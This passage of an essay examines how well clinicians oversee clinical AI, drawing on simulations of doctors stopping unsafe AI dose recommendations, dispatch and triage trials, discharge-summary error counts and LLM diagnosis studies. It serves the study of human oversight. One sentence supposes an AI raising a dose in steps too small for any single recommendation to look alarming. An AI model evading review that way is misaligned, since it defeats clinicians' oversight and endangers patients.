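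*The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* found no significant change in accuracy when 22 radiologists were given different figures for how many chest X-rays in a set were abnormal. The true number was always 15 of 30. But *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports that in two studies of this design, radiologists spent 8–10 seconds on each normal image when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17–18 seconds when they expected the most. The figures may have left accuracy unchanged because a number announced beforehand has less influence than weeks of normal scans.

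#### From searching to checking advice

Checking a dose differs from searching a picture because the number is in plain view and the doctor only has to judge whether it is acceptable. Caruso and colleagues describe classification tasks in which people who got no feedback shifted in the opposite direction. As bad examples became rare, they began to count borderline ones as bad. Emergency doctors get little feedback, so rare errors could conceivably make them refuse more good doses.

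Findings are also mixed on whether people catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an earlier experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and detected failures about equally well on all three. But each participant watched all three displays and may have formed one level of trust for the whole set. Even the 95% display was far less reliable than a hospital would want.

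The high error rate at Imperial probably inflated the stop rate for unsafe doses. The mammogram study allows a rough estimate of the effect. If its rise in missed cancers came entirely from a higher threshold for reporting cancer, that threshold moved by about 0.65 standard deviations. With the same shift, the Imperial doctors would stop about 62% of unsafe doses instead of 83%, and about 11% of safe doses instead of 29%.

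With ten unsafe doses in 1,000, about four would get through, up from fewer than two, but doctors would also stop about 174 fewer safe doses. That could be an improvement overall. Under the condition worked out earlier, review would do more good than harm as long as doctors worsened less than about 5% of the safe doses they stopped, compared with 3% at the original rates. The change would be for the worse if the two extra unsafe doses were lethal.

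### Other differences from a real ward

The planted doses were also extreme, and subtler errors would be harder to catch. If subtler errors raised a doctor's suspicion only half as far above its level for safe doses, and her threshold stayed the same, she would stop about 58% of them. Using extreme doses probably biases the results at least as much as using frequent errors does, and errors in a hospital would be both subtler and rarer.

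The doctors in the Imperial simulation had no time limit and one patient at a time. In the experiment on monitoring automated displays, participants detected failures less well under a high workload, so a calm simulation probably overstates the stop rate. That experiment did not test interruptions separately, and a doctor called away while still wondering about a dose may never return to the question.

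The effect of a sequence of decisions is harder to predict. The Imperial doctors made only one decision for each patient, whereas on a ward they would see how the patient responded and could correct a bad dose an hour later. But an AI could also raise a dose in steps so small that no single recommendation looked alarming. Doctors in intensive care also don't usually prescribe exact hourly doses. They normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. The nurse would be another check that the simulation left out.

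The AI's novelty probably also raised the stop rate, because people tend to examine an unfamiliar system closely. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that almost never fail come to underestimate the chance of an error. Long experience could also teach doctors where a particular AI goes wrong, but only if they find out about its mistakes.

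The warning that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients probably made the doctors more willing to stop both safe and unsafe doses. The effect of such a warning may not last. Fleck and Mitroff warned their searchers that targets would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically, but those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the targets.

The doctors also knew that researchers were watching them. When Miyazaki filmed the students, they missed 30.7% of the rarest targets, compared with 33.4% when he did not, and their false alarms did not change significantly. A bias of that size would hardly matter, but an experimenter at the bedside and a pair of eye-tracking glasses might have a stronger effect than two cameras.

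Using volunteers could bias the result in either direction, since an interest in AI might make a doctor more trusting of it or more alert to its faults. The Imperial team recruited partly by convenience and partly by advertising in one hospital trust. The doctors with experience of AI research behaved much like the rest, but there were only eight of them, and they were shown 16 unsafe recommendations in total.

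Most of these differences raise the simulated stop rate for unsafe advice. Their effects overlap, so nobody can simply add them up and subtract the total from 83%. For example, a busy doctor may also be the one who relies most on the AI's past accuracy.

### The price of realistic error rates

The Imperial team set aside 45 minutes for six patients, or 7.5 minutes each. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, researchers would need 7,600 cases (76/0.01) to collect 76 unsafe trials. At 7.5 minutes per case, that would take 950 hours.

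| Share of advice that is unsafe | Cases needed | Total hours | Hours for each of 38 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 228 | 28.5 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1,520 | 190 | 5 |
| 1% | 7,600 | 950 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 76,000 | 9,500 | 250 |

If 1% of doses were unsafe, each doctor would spend 25 hours in the simulation suite and see only two unsafe doses. That would only produce an estimate of how often doctors stop unsafe doses. Researchers would need about 163 unsafe trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 83% to 70%, assuming every trial were independent. The rare-error condition alone would take more than 2,000 hours.

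On-screen cases take much less time. At the 80 seconds per case in the study by Nagendran and colleagues, 7,600 cases would take about 169 hours, or four and a half hours per doctor. Tasks that involve watching instead of deciding take even less time. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people each monitor three automated feeds for 40 minutes, and the automation failed only twice per person. That gave 146 chances to catch a failure in about 49 hours, though participants had no patient to examine and treat.

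### What simulation does better than live care

In a simulation, researchers can recommend 12 times the right dose of noradrenaline to see whether the doctor objects, without putting a patient at risk. They can also find dangerous designs before hospitals use them on patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past records but made patients' outcomes worse when a hospital used it.

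Simulation also lets researchers decide in advance which advice is wrong. Hospital records rarely show this, because an error that nobody noticed goes unrecorded. Evans and colleagues report that when experts re-examined old mammograms, estimates of the share of cancers radiologists had missed ranged from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the experts already knew about the later cancer. Evans and colleagues knew which 50 women in their own study had cancer.

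A simulation can also show every doctor the same bad dose, so differences between patients can't explain why some doctors stop it less often. On real wards, senior doctors may get the hardest patients, so if they stop a smaller share of errors, that may reflect their patients more than their skill. A comparison between two screen designs in the same simulation may also hold on a ward, even if the simulation overstates how often doctors stop errors with both designs.

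Poor results from a simulation are much more informative than good ones. If doctors with one patient and time to think still let through 17% of grossly wrong doses, it would be optimistic to expect better from a crowded department.

### Designs closer to real work

Researchers could test the effect of rarity by showing doctors the same errors in the same room, with errors in one in three cases for half the doctors and one in 100 for the rest. Evans and colleagues could not do this with mammograms, because radiologists would immediately notice if half their screening patients had cancer. The 169 hours are feasible if the cases are shown on screen and spread over several long shifts. A smaller bedside experiment could then test whether a patient's presence changes the result.

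Airports already test screeners on rare targets during live work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells the screener at once if she finds it. Supervisors use the results to monitor each screener. A hospital could similarly add scans of fictitious patients, with wrong AI readings, to the worklist and keep them out of real records.

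Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, extra targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, apparently because targets then seemed more common. In one simulated screening experiment from *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, fake targets almost tripled the false alarms. A hospital would therefore have to plant very few errors. If a department gets 1,000 AI recommendations a month and ten are wrong, planting two more errors would raise the error rate only from 1% to 1.2%. At that rate, the department would take 38 months to collect 76 planted errors, while ten departments together could do it in about four.

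Planting a wrong noradrenaline dose recommendation is harder, because the doctor needs a patient to examine. A hospital could put a mannequin in an empty bay of a working department and run the drill during a normal shift, with the usual phone calls and other patients competing for her attention. She would know the mannequin was not a patient, but not whether the AI's advice was wrong. The drill would take staff away from real patients, so the hospital would need to be able to stop it at any moment.

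Repeating such drills with the same staff after six and twelve months would show whether their stop rates fell. The hospital would also have to record how often they opened the AI on ordinary shifts, since staff who no longer use it are not overseeing it.

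## AI in working emergency services

Emergency services that use AI on real patients work under conditions that simulations leave out. Most research on these services measures outcomes, such as how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise or how long patients stay. To measure oversight, researchers also have to establish which of the AI's outputs were wrong and what staff did about each one. Few have done so, though some outcome trials published enough figures to work out part of this.

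### Recognising a cardiac arrest by phone

When somebody's heart stops at home, the dispatcher has to recognise this from the caller's description and then talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second and put a warning on the dispatcher's main screen once the probability passed a threshold. The dispatchers, mostly nurses, could ignore the warning, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

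Each time the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomly showed or hid the warning. They then compared 654 calls in which a national registry confirmed that the patient's heart had stopped.

| | Warning shown (318 calls) | Warning hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
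| Dispatcher began instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts are compatible with the warnings lowering recognition by about 2 percentage points or raising it by about 7.

The result was disappointing because the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the warnings and that more training might have helped.

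The trial's figures suggest another explanation. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, the gap between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no warning missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so the improvement could not have reached 10 points even if dispatchers had followed every warning.

Dispatchers missed few arrests in the comparison because it included only those the software had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognise too. If dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests the software detected and 77.5% of all arrests, they recognised only about 4% of the ones it missed. The true figure is surely higher, since the researchers excluded some kinds of call from the comparison and may have judged recognition differently in the two analyses. But the estimate suggests that dispatchers' errors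 and the software's are strongly correlated, which limits how much a second check can add.

A later analysis by Blomberg's team found that the software's misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026). This helps to explain the overlap, since a dispatcher on the same call hears the same words.

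#### Half a measure of oversight

Dispatchers who saw a correct warning of cardiac arrest still missed the arrest in 22 of 318 calls. If we count each miss as a rejected warning, they rejected about 7% of correct warnings. Had they acted on all of these warnings, they would have caught the 22 missed arrests and recognised the others an average of 20 seconds sooner.

However, more than 80% of the warnings were false, and a dispatcher cannot heed only the correct ones. A dispatcher who has learned that most warnings are wrong has good reason to keep listening to the caller before sending a doctor.

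To judge the dispatchers as overseers, we would also need to know how often they rightly ignored a false warning. The two groups together had 4,283 false warnings, and in 1,519 of these calls the dispatcher sent less than a full cardiac-arrest response. Blomberg and colleagues do not separate the calls in which the dispatcher saw the warning from those in which it was hidden. That comparison would have shown whether false warnings led dispatchers to send doctors to patients who did not need them. Obeying every warning would have meant sending 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens, a modest increase.

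The software in this trial is now eight years old, and research on live calls has advanced slowly since. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. One later study of a live system found that the software detected 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The study did not measure how dispatchers responded to the software's warnings. The review's only two studies of systems built on large language models used simulated calls or scenarios. The review excluded preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed some of the newest work.

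### Deciding who gets the next ambulance

The other randomised trial contains much more about oversight. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two Swedish dispatch centres at times when several patients were waiting and one ambulance had become free. A nurse had already judged each patient to be low priority, but some were sicker than they had sounded on the phone.

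The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a random half of cases, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was lower. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they chose. In the other half, the software calculated the scores but did not show them.

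The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, a standard measure based on vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure, which the ambulance crews recorded when they arrived. Ties counted as correct.

| How the first ambulance was allocated | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the risk scores | 62.5% |
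| By dispatchers who could see the risk scores | 68.3% |
| Always to the patient marked by the software | 72.2% |

The gain from 62.5% to 68.3% only just reached statistical significance. Spangler and colleagues warn that whether it is significant can depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs. They stopped the trial at 1,245 of the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

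#### What the dispatchers' departures cost

Dispatchers who saw the risk scores followed them in 80.9% of 660 situations and departed from them in about 126. They made the correct choice in about 451 situations, but would have done so in about 477 if they had always followed the scores. Their departures therefore led to about 26 fewer correct choices overall.

These figures also imply that the dispatchers corrected at most about 27% of the software's mistakes. The software marked the wrong patient about 183 times. If the dispatchers corrected x of those mistakes, they must have changed about x + 26 correct choices to wrong ones to produce the net loss. The two together cannot exceed the 126 departures, so x is at most 50, and the dispatchers changed between 26 and 76 correct choices to wrong ones.

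The comparison favours the software a little, because its developers weighted its risk score to behave like the early warning score, whereas a nurse may reasonably care about something else. An old man with a broken hip can be in agony with nearly normal vital signs, but sending him the first ambulance would count as a mistake by the trial's standard. However, dispatchers were supposed to exclude cases where distance or danger at the scene should decide who got the first ambulance, so their choices should mostly reflect how ill they thought the patients were.

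Dispatchers also seem to have made little use of the software's confidence, which it showed by colour. Its choice would have been correct in 78.5% of the situations it marked red and 67.4% of those it marked orange. Dispatchers' own judgement was therefore more likely to be useful in the orange situations, and a good overseer would object more often there. But they followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange.

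In an unplanned analysis, dispatchers with the risk scores took a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance after the comparison, versus 202 seconds for those without them. The difference could mean that the software helped dispatchers settle arguments quickly, or that they thought less once they had an answer.

Spangler and colleagues found no clear change in how often dispatchers followed the tool over nearly four years, but dispatchers may still have slowly lost interest in it. The estimated odds of following it fell by 2% a month, with a confidence interval that only just included no change. Over 46 months, a fall at that rate would more than halve the odds.

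### Triage at the hospital door

Emergency departments have used AI to support triage on a larger scale. *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, a multisite American study that Andrew Taylor and colleagues published in NEJM AI. Their software, which is not a language model, shows the triage nurse a recommendation for each patient, and the nurse decides. The researchers reported that triage improved and patients moved through the department faster. Nurses with the tool were also more attentive to patients who went on to need a hospital bed, an operation or intensive care.

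These outcomes are good, but they do not measure how well the nurses oversaw the software. Triage would improve if nurses accepted good recommendations, or if the screen only reminded them to look harder at quiet patients. To separate these explanations, we have to look at the patients for whom the nurse and the software chose different levels of urgency, and at what each of those patients turned out to need.

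Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the tool. Three of them, Scott Levin, Ben Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, list the company Danaher Diagnostics as their affiliation in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the same software. A study by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence, though the commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong.

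Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared how well nurses and software predicted at triage which patients would be admitted, using 46,912 live visits to six emergency departments in September and October 2024. Nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the software 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted, and the software 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the software's did not improve the results.

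The nurses recorded their own predictions and were not reviewing the software's, so this was a contest and not a test of oversight.

### When doctors stop opening the AI

All of these systems show their output to a person. SHAKED combines several large language models to advise on the diagnosis and treatment of emergency patients, and a doctor has to open it. Researchers evaluated it for four weeks in two parallel units of a large emergency department, only one of which had the system. The study included 1,138 patients and was published in Nature Medicine.

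*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers detected no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could be due to chance.

Meanwhile, doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% of opportunities to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour of her shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours and one in 15 after eight.

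Yesil blames exhaustion, which is plausible, but the work also changes during a shift. Towards the end, a doctor may see fewer new patients and spend more time arranging beds for those she has already assessed, which requires less diagnostic advice. The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they opened it when they expected it to be worth the effort.

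The study measured the quality of the advice, its uptake and some outcomes, but not oversight. Reviewers found one inappropriate output in a sample of 100, which is too few to calculate how often doctors stop bad advice. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. The absence of adverse events is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but doctors may have caught the bad advice, ignored all the advice or never received any that was dangerous.

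How much the fall in use matters depends on whether the doctor is in the loop or on the loop. SHAKED has a human in the loop, so when a tired doctor leaves it closed, her patient gets the care he would have got without it. If an AI were changing treatment by itself with the doctor on the loop, a doctor too tired to check it would leave it running unsupervised. A hospital that moved from the first arrangement to the second could not assume that low use was harmless.

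### What doctors correct in a discharge summary

Discharge documents are useful for studying oversight because the AI's draft and the doctor's final version are both kept. Comparing them shows which mistakes the doctor removed.

Comparing the overall quality of notes is a weaker test of oversight, because it doesn't show whether physicians removed the errors in an AI draft. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both by hand and by editing drafts from a language model. Reviewers scored the notes from 1 to 5. The edited notes scored higher than those written by hand on every measure, including correctness (4.38 against 4.20), but lower than the unedited drafts on completeness (4.23 against 4.34). The physicians may have deleted useful details or trimmed padding, and the average scores don't show which.

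*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted in October, reports a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department in which researchers counted errors directly. They assigned 153 children either to the usual documents, assembled from templates, or to drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

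| Error in the AI's drafts | Found | Removed or corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions with no support in the child's record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviations expanded into the wrong words | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

This is a rare direct measure of oversight. The errors were the model's own, the doctors were doing their normal work with real children, and the researchers knew how many errors each draft contained before a doctor reviewed it. A hospital that checked only signatures would have found that a doctor had approved every document. Counting edits would have suggested careful review, because doctors changed 83% of the drafts, but it would not have revealed the 16 wrong expansions.

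With only 22 additions and 22 abbreviations, the results are compatible with a true removal rate between 60% and 95% for additions and a true correction rate between 11% and 50% for abbreviations. These ranges treat the errors as independent, although one hurried doctor could account for several. Even so, chance does not easily explain the gap between the two kinds of error.

Doctors' knowledge of their patients may make invented findings easier to catch than wrongly expanded abbreviations. A doctor who has just examined a child will be surprised to read about a rash she never saw, but a wrong expansion is less surprising. Suppose she types "NAD", meaning "no abnormality detected", and the draft says "no acute distress". The phrase is fluent, appears where she expects it, and is probably true of a child who is about to go home. She may read her own meaning into it, or trust the software with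 such a clerical task and not read it at all, which would be automation bias.

Errors were common in this trial, with 44 in 58 drafts, so the low-prevalence effect is a poor explanation for the misses. The subtlety of the errors explains them better. The Imperial doctors stopped 83% of extreme doses, close to the 82% of unsupported additions removed here, but the tasks were so different that the similarity is a coincidence. The trial does support the suspicion that the stop rate for obvious errors is a poor guide to the rate for subtle ones.

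Some doctors may have noticed a clumsy expansion but left it because they thought it harmless. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential, and the trial can't exclude this explanation. If it is right, the 27% reflects how much doctors cared about tidy wording as well as how vigilant they were. Yesil also doesn't report how often doctors altered text that had been right, so we know the stop rate only for wrong outputs.

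The AI drafts made no difference to the trial's main outcome, which was whether families understood the information they took home. On that result alone, the researchers would have reported a safe and unremarkable tool.

### A larger test in Kenyan clinics

The most comparable large trial outside emergency care tested AI Consult, the tool that alerts Kenyan clinicians to possible mistakes in their notes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation, so the cases were mostly fevers, coughs and stomach complaints.

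Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the others. Because the adjustment reversed the direction of a small difference, neither the raw nor the adjusted result supports a firm conclusion. Reviewers did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool.

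Agweyu and colleagues also examined oversight. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red alert. The tool gives this alert when it classifies something in the clinician's notes as wrong or harmful.

| What the panel found | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| AI's advice neutral | 40 |
| AI's advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
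| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision justified | 284 |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 716 |

Most of the 716 unjustified decisions cannot be explained by clinicians following bad advice. The panel judged only 42 outputs unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of the unjustified decisions came after advice it had not judged that way. Clinicians declined the advice altogether only 232 times, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. The panel seems mainly to have faulted clinicians for not following enough of the good advice.

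The clinicians' errors were therefore mostly the opposite of automation bias. But the panel was working from records, and a clinician in the room may have known that a patient could not pay for a test or would not return for the result. The sample also includes only cases in which the AI flagged something the clinician had already written. People may be more resistant to changing a decision they have made than to taking advice that comes first, such as a recommended dose at the bedside. The sample also provides no evidence about mistakes that the AI failed to flag.

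Even a sample of 1,000 with 42 unsafe outputs would give only a rough estimate of how often clinicians stop bad advice. The tool ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably produce fewer unsafe outputs, making that rate even harder to measure.

### Oversight after the launch

Researchers watched the staff in all of these studies, at least through their records. Ordinary use may involve much less scrutiny. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

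The 12 studies lacked the systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which somebody monitors the system across many patients and can have it changed. Yesil goes further than this finding in writing that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A mechanism can exist without a study reporting it, and doctors can still accept or refuse individual recommendations at a hospital where no committee ever looks at the overall pattern.

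In the Swedish ambulance trial, a monitoring committee regularly checked whether the software's risk scores still matched the vital signs that crews recorded. Early in the trial, the committee suspected that the match was getting worse, and the developers retrained the software on newer data. But the committee did not check how well dispatchers corrected the software. The researchers did not work out how much worse the results were when dispatchers departed from the scores until the trial had ended, nearly four years after the first ambulance went out.

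## Whether clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone

Swedish dispatchers who could see the software's risk scores chose the right patient more often than dispatchers who could not, but less often than if they had always followed the software. When an AI is right more often than the person overseeing it, human review may add more errors than it removes, so hospitals have to consider whether patients would be safer without the review.

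### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* provides the earlier baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

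| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than the stronger of the two alone (synergy). The last two rows matter most for oversight, because in more than 95% of these systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

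In one set of experiments in the pool, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why equally accurate advice helped people beat the AI on the birds but not on the reviews.

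The −0.23 figure slightly understates how well the combinations did. Each experiment compared the combination with either the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, and luck inflates the higher of two close scores. The participants also included students and online workers as well as doctors, and most of the experiments predate the use of large language models in medicine.

Later reviews of clinical studies reached similar conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and AI together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, of which 121 (86%) reported positive findings.

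Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness. It is the share of studies that found a benefit of any size, and a study could qualify because its users liked the system. The benefit was measured against people working without AI, not against the AI alone, although 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison also scored the AI alone. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions defined success by what happened to patients.

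The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AIs made more reliable diagnoses than other groups, because people and AI tended to make different errors. But a group decision differs from review, in which one doctor can overrule a correct answer. The study also used only written cases.

### A language model and real emergency records

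Much depends on whether the clinician or the AI is stronger, so the most relevant recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Science*, April 2026). They tested OpenAI's o1 models, from late 2024, on several sets of written cases and on the records of 76 emergency room patients at a Boston teaching hospital.

An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the emergency experiment in more detail. The researchers drew patients at random from a two-week period, but only from those the hospital had admitted to general medicine or intensive care. They took the text of each record at three points. At triage, it contained little more than the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and the nurse's notes. At the emergency doctor's assessment, it also included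 the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. At the last point, it included the admission notes as well.

The model and two specialists in internal medicine received the same text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who had determined the true diagnosis from the full record, scored every list from 0 to 5 without knowing its source. They could seldom tell whether a person or an AI had written it. A list counted as correct if it scored 4 or 5, which meant it included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

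| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about nine more patients than the better physician. By admission, the gap had narrowed to two patients and the differences were not statistically significant. The scoring involved considerable judgement, since the two scorers initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

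These are impressive results for a two-year-old model, and current models would probably do better. But the experiment tested a narrow part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A list of five diagnoses does not settle those questions. The sample also included no one the hospital had sent home, so we cannot tell from it how often the model would miss a heart attack in someone who seemed well enough to leave.

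In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the study had not analysed where, or for whom, the model failed. The model made errors at triage in 25 of 76 patients, and these might be concentrated among elderly people or those who speak little English. A doctor overseeing the model would need to know which patients it tends to get wrong in order to focus on them.

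The model also depended on clinicians' work. From the second stage onwards, the record included the treating doctor's reasoning, and at admission it included that doctor's assessment and plan. The comparison was fair because the two physicians had the same notes, but it shows how well an AI can diagnose after clinicians have questioned and examined the patient and written down what they think. Without those clinicians, an AI would have had much less information.

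### An AI that ran the case by itself

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a study from the Wharton School, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in BodyInteract, a computer simulation that medical students use for training. With nobody reviewing its decisions, the AI had to question the virtual patient, order tests, interpret X-rays and lung sounds, and give treatment while the patient's condition changed.

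The AI worked through four cases 60 times each: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. The researchers compared it with 14,691 runs from student accounts and with one experienced emergency physician, who played each case once.

| | AI | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the low blood sugar case | 100% | 94.9% |
| Completed the pneumonia case | 88.3% | 77.8% |
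| Completed the three emergency room cases | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Correct diagnosis in those three cases | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Average time in those three cases | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Recommended conversation with the patient in those cases | 22% | 62% |

The AI's advantage over students in completing the three emergency cases is larger than the raw difference, because most of the student runs were of the stroke case, which students found easiest. Adjusting for this puts the advantage at about 20 percentage points. The physician ran out of time on the heart failure case but completed the others. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar menus, which took up most of the physician's time. Software pressed the buttons for the AI, so its speed is weak evidence of faster clinical thinking.

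The AI gave about 31 wrong diagnoses in the 180 emergency runs, and 27 of them were in the pneumonia case, where it often diagnosed sepsis instead. The researchers defend this because the patient arguably had sepsis caused by pneumonia. A doctor who changed the diagnosis to pneumonia would have raised the AI's score, perhaps without changing the treatment. Diagnostic accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of how much a doctor's review helps.

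The study's most important claim for oversight is that the AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it was right more often when it was more confident. If so, doctors could leave the confident decisions to the AI and check the rest. But the main evidence for calibration is circular. The researchers grouped the AI's predictions by the probability it gave to the *true* diagnosis and found that it was right every time this exceeded 60%. That result was guaranteed, because a diagnosis with more than half the probability must be the AI's first choice. A proper test would group predictions by the probability the AI gave to its first choice, and count how often that choice was wrong.

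Meincke and colleagues say their results do not justify leaving patients with an unsupervised model. They did not test the AI with a doctor reviewing it, so the study cannot show whether review would have corrected the failed runs or made some of the successful ones fail.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested doctors and AI working together in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). A puzzling earlier result on the same written cases prompted the trial. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but doctors who could consult it scored only 76%, barely more than the 74% of doctors without it.

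For the new trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to work as a partner. It analysed each case and set out where its conclusions agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned them either to see the AI's analysis first or to answer first and revise after seeing it. The second group's first answers also provided the score for doctors without AI.

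| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources, such as search engines | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, doctor second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

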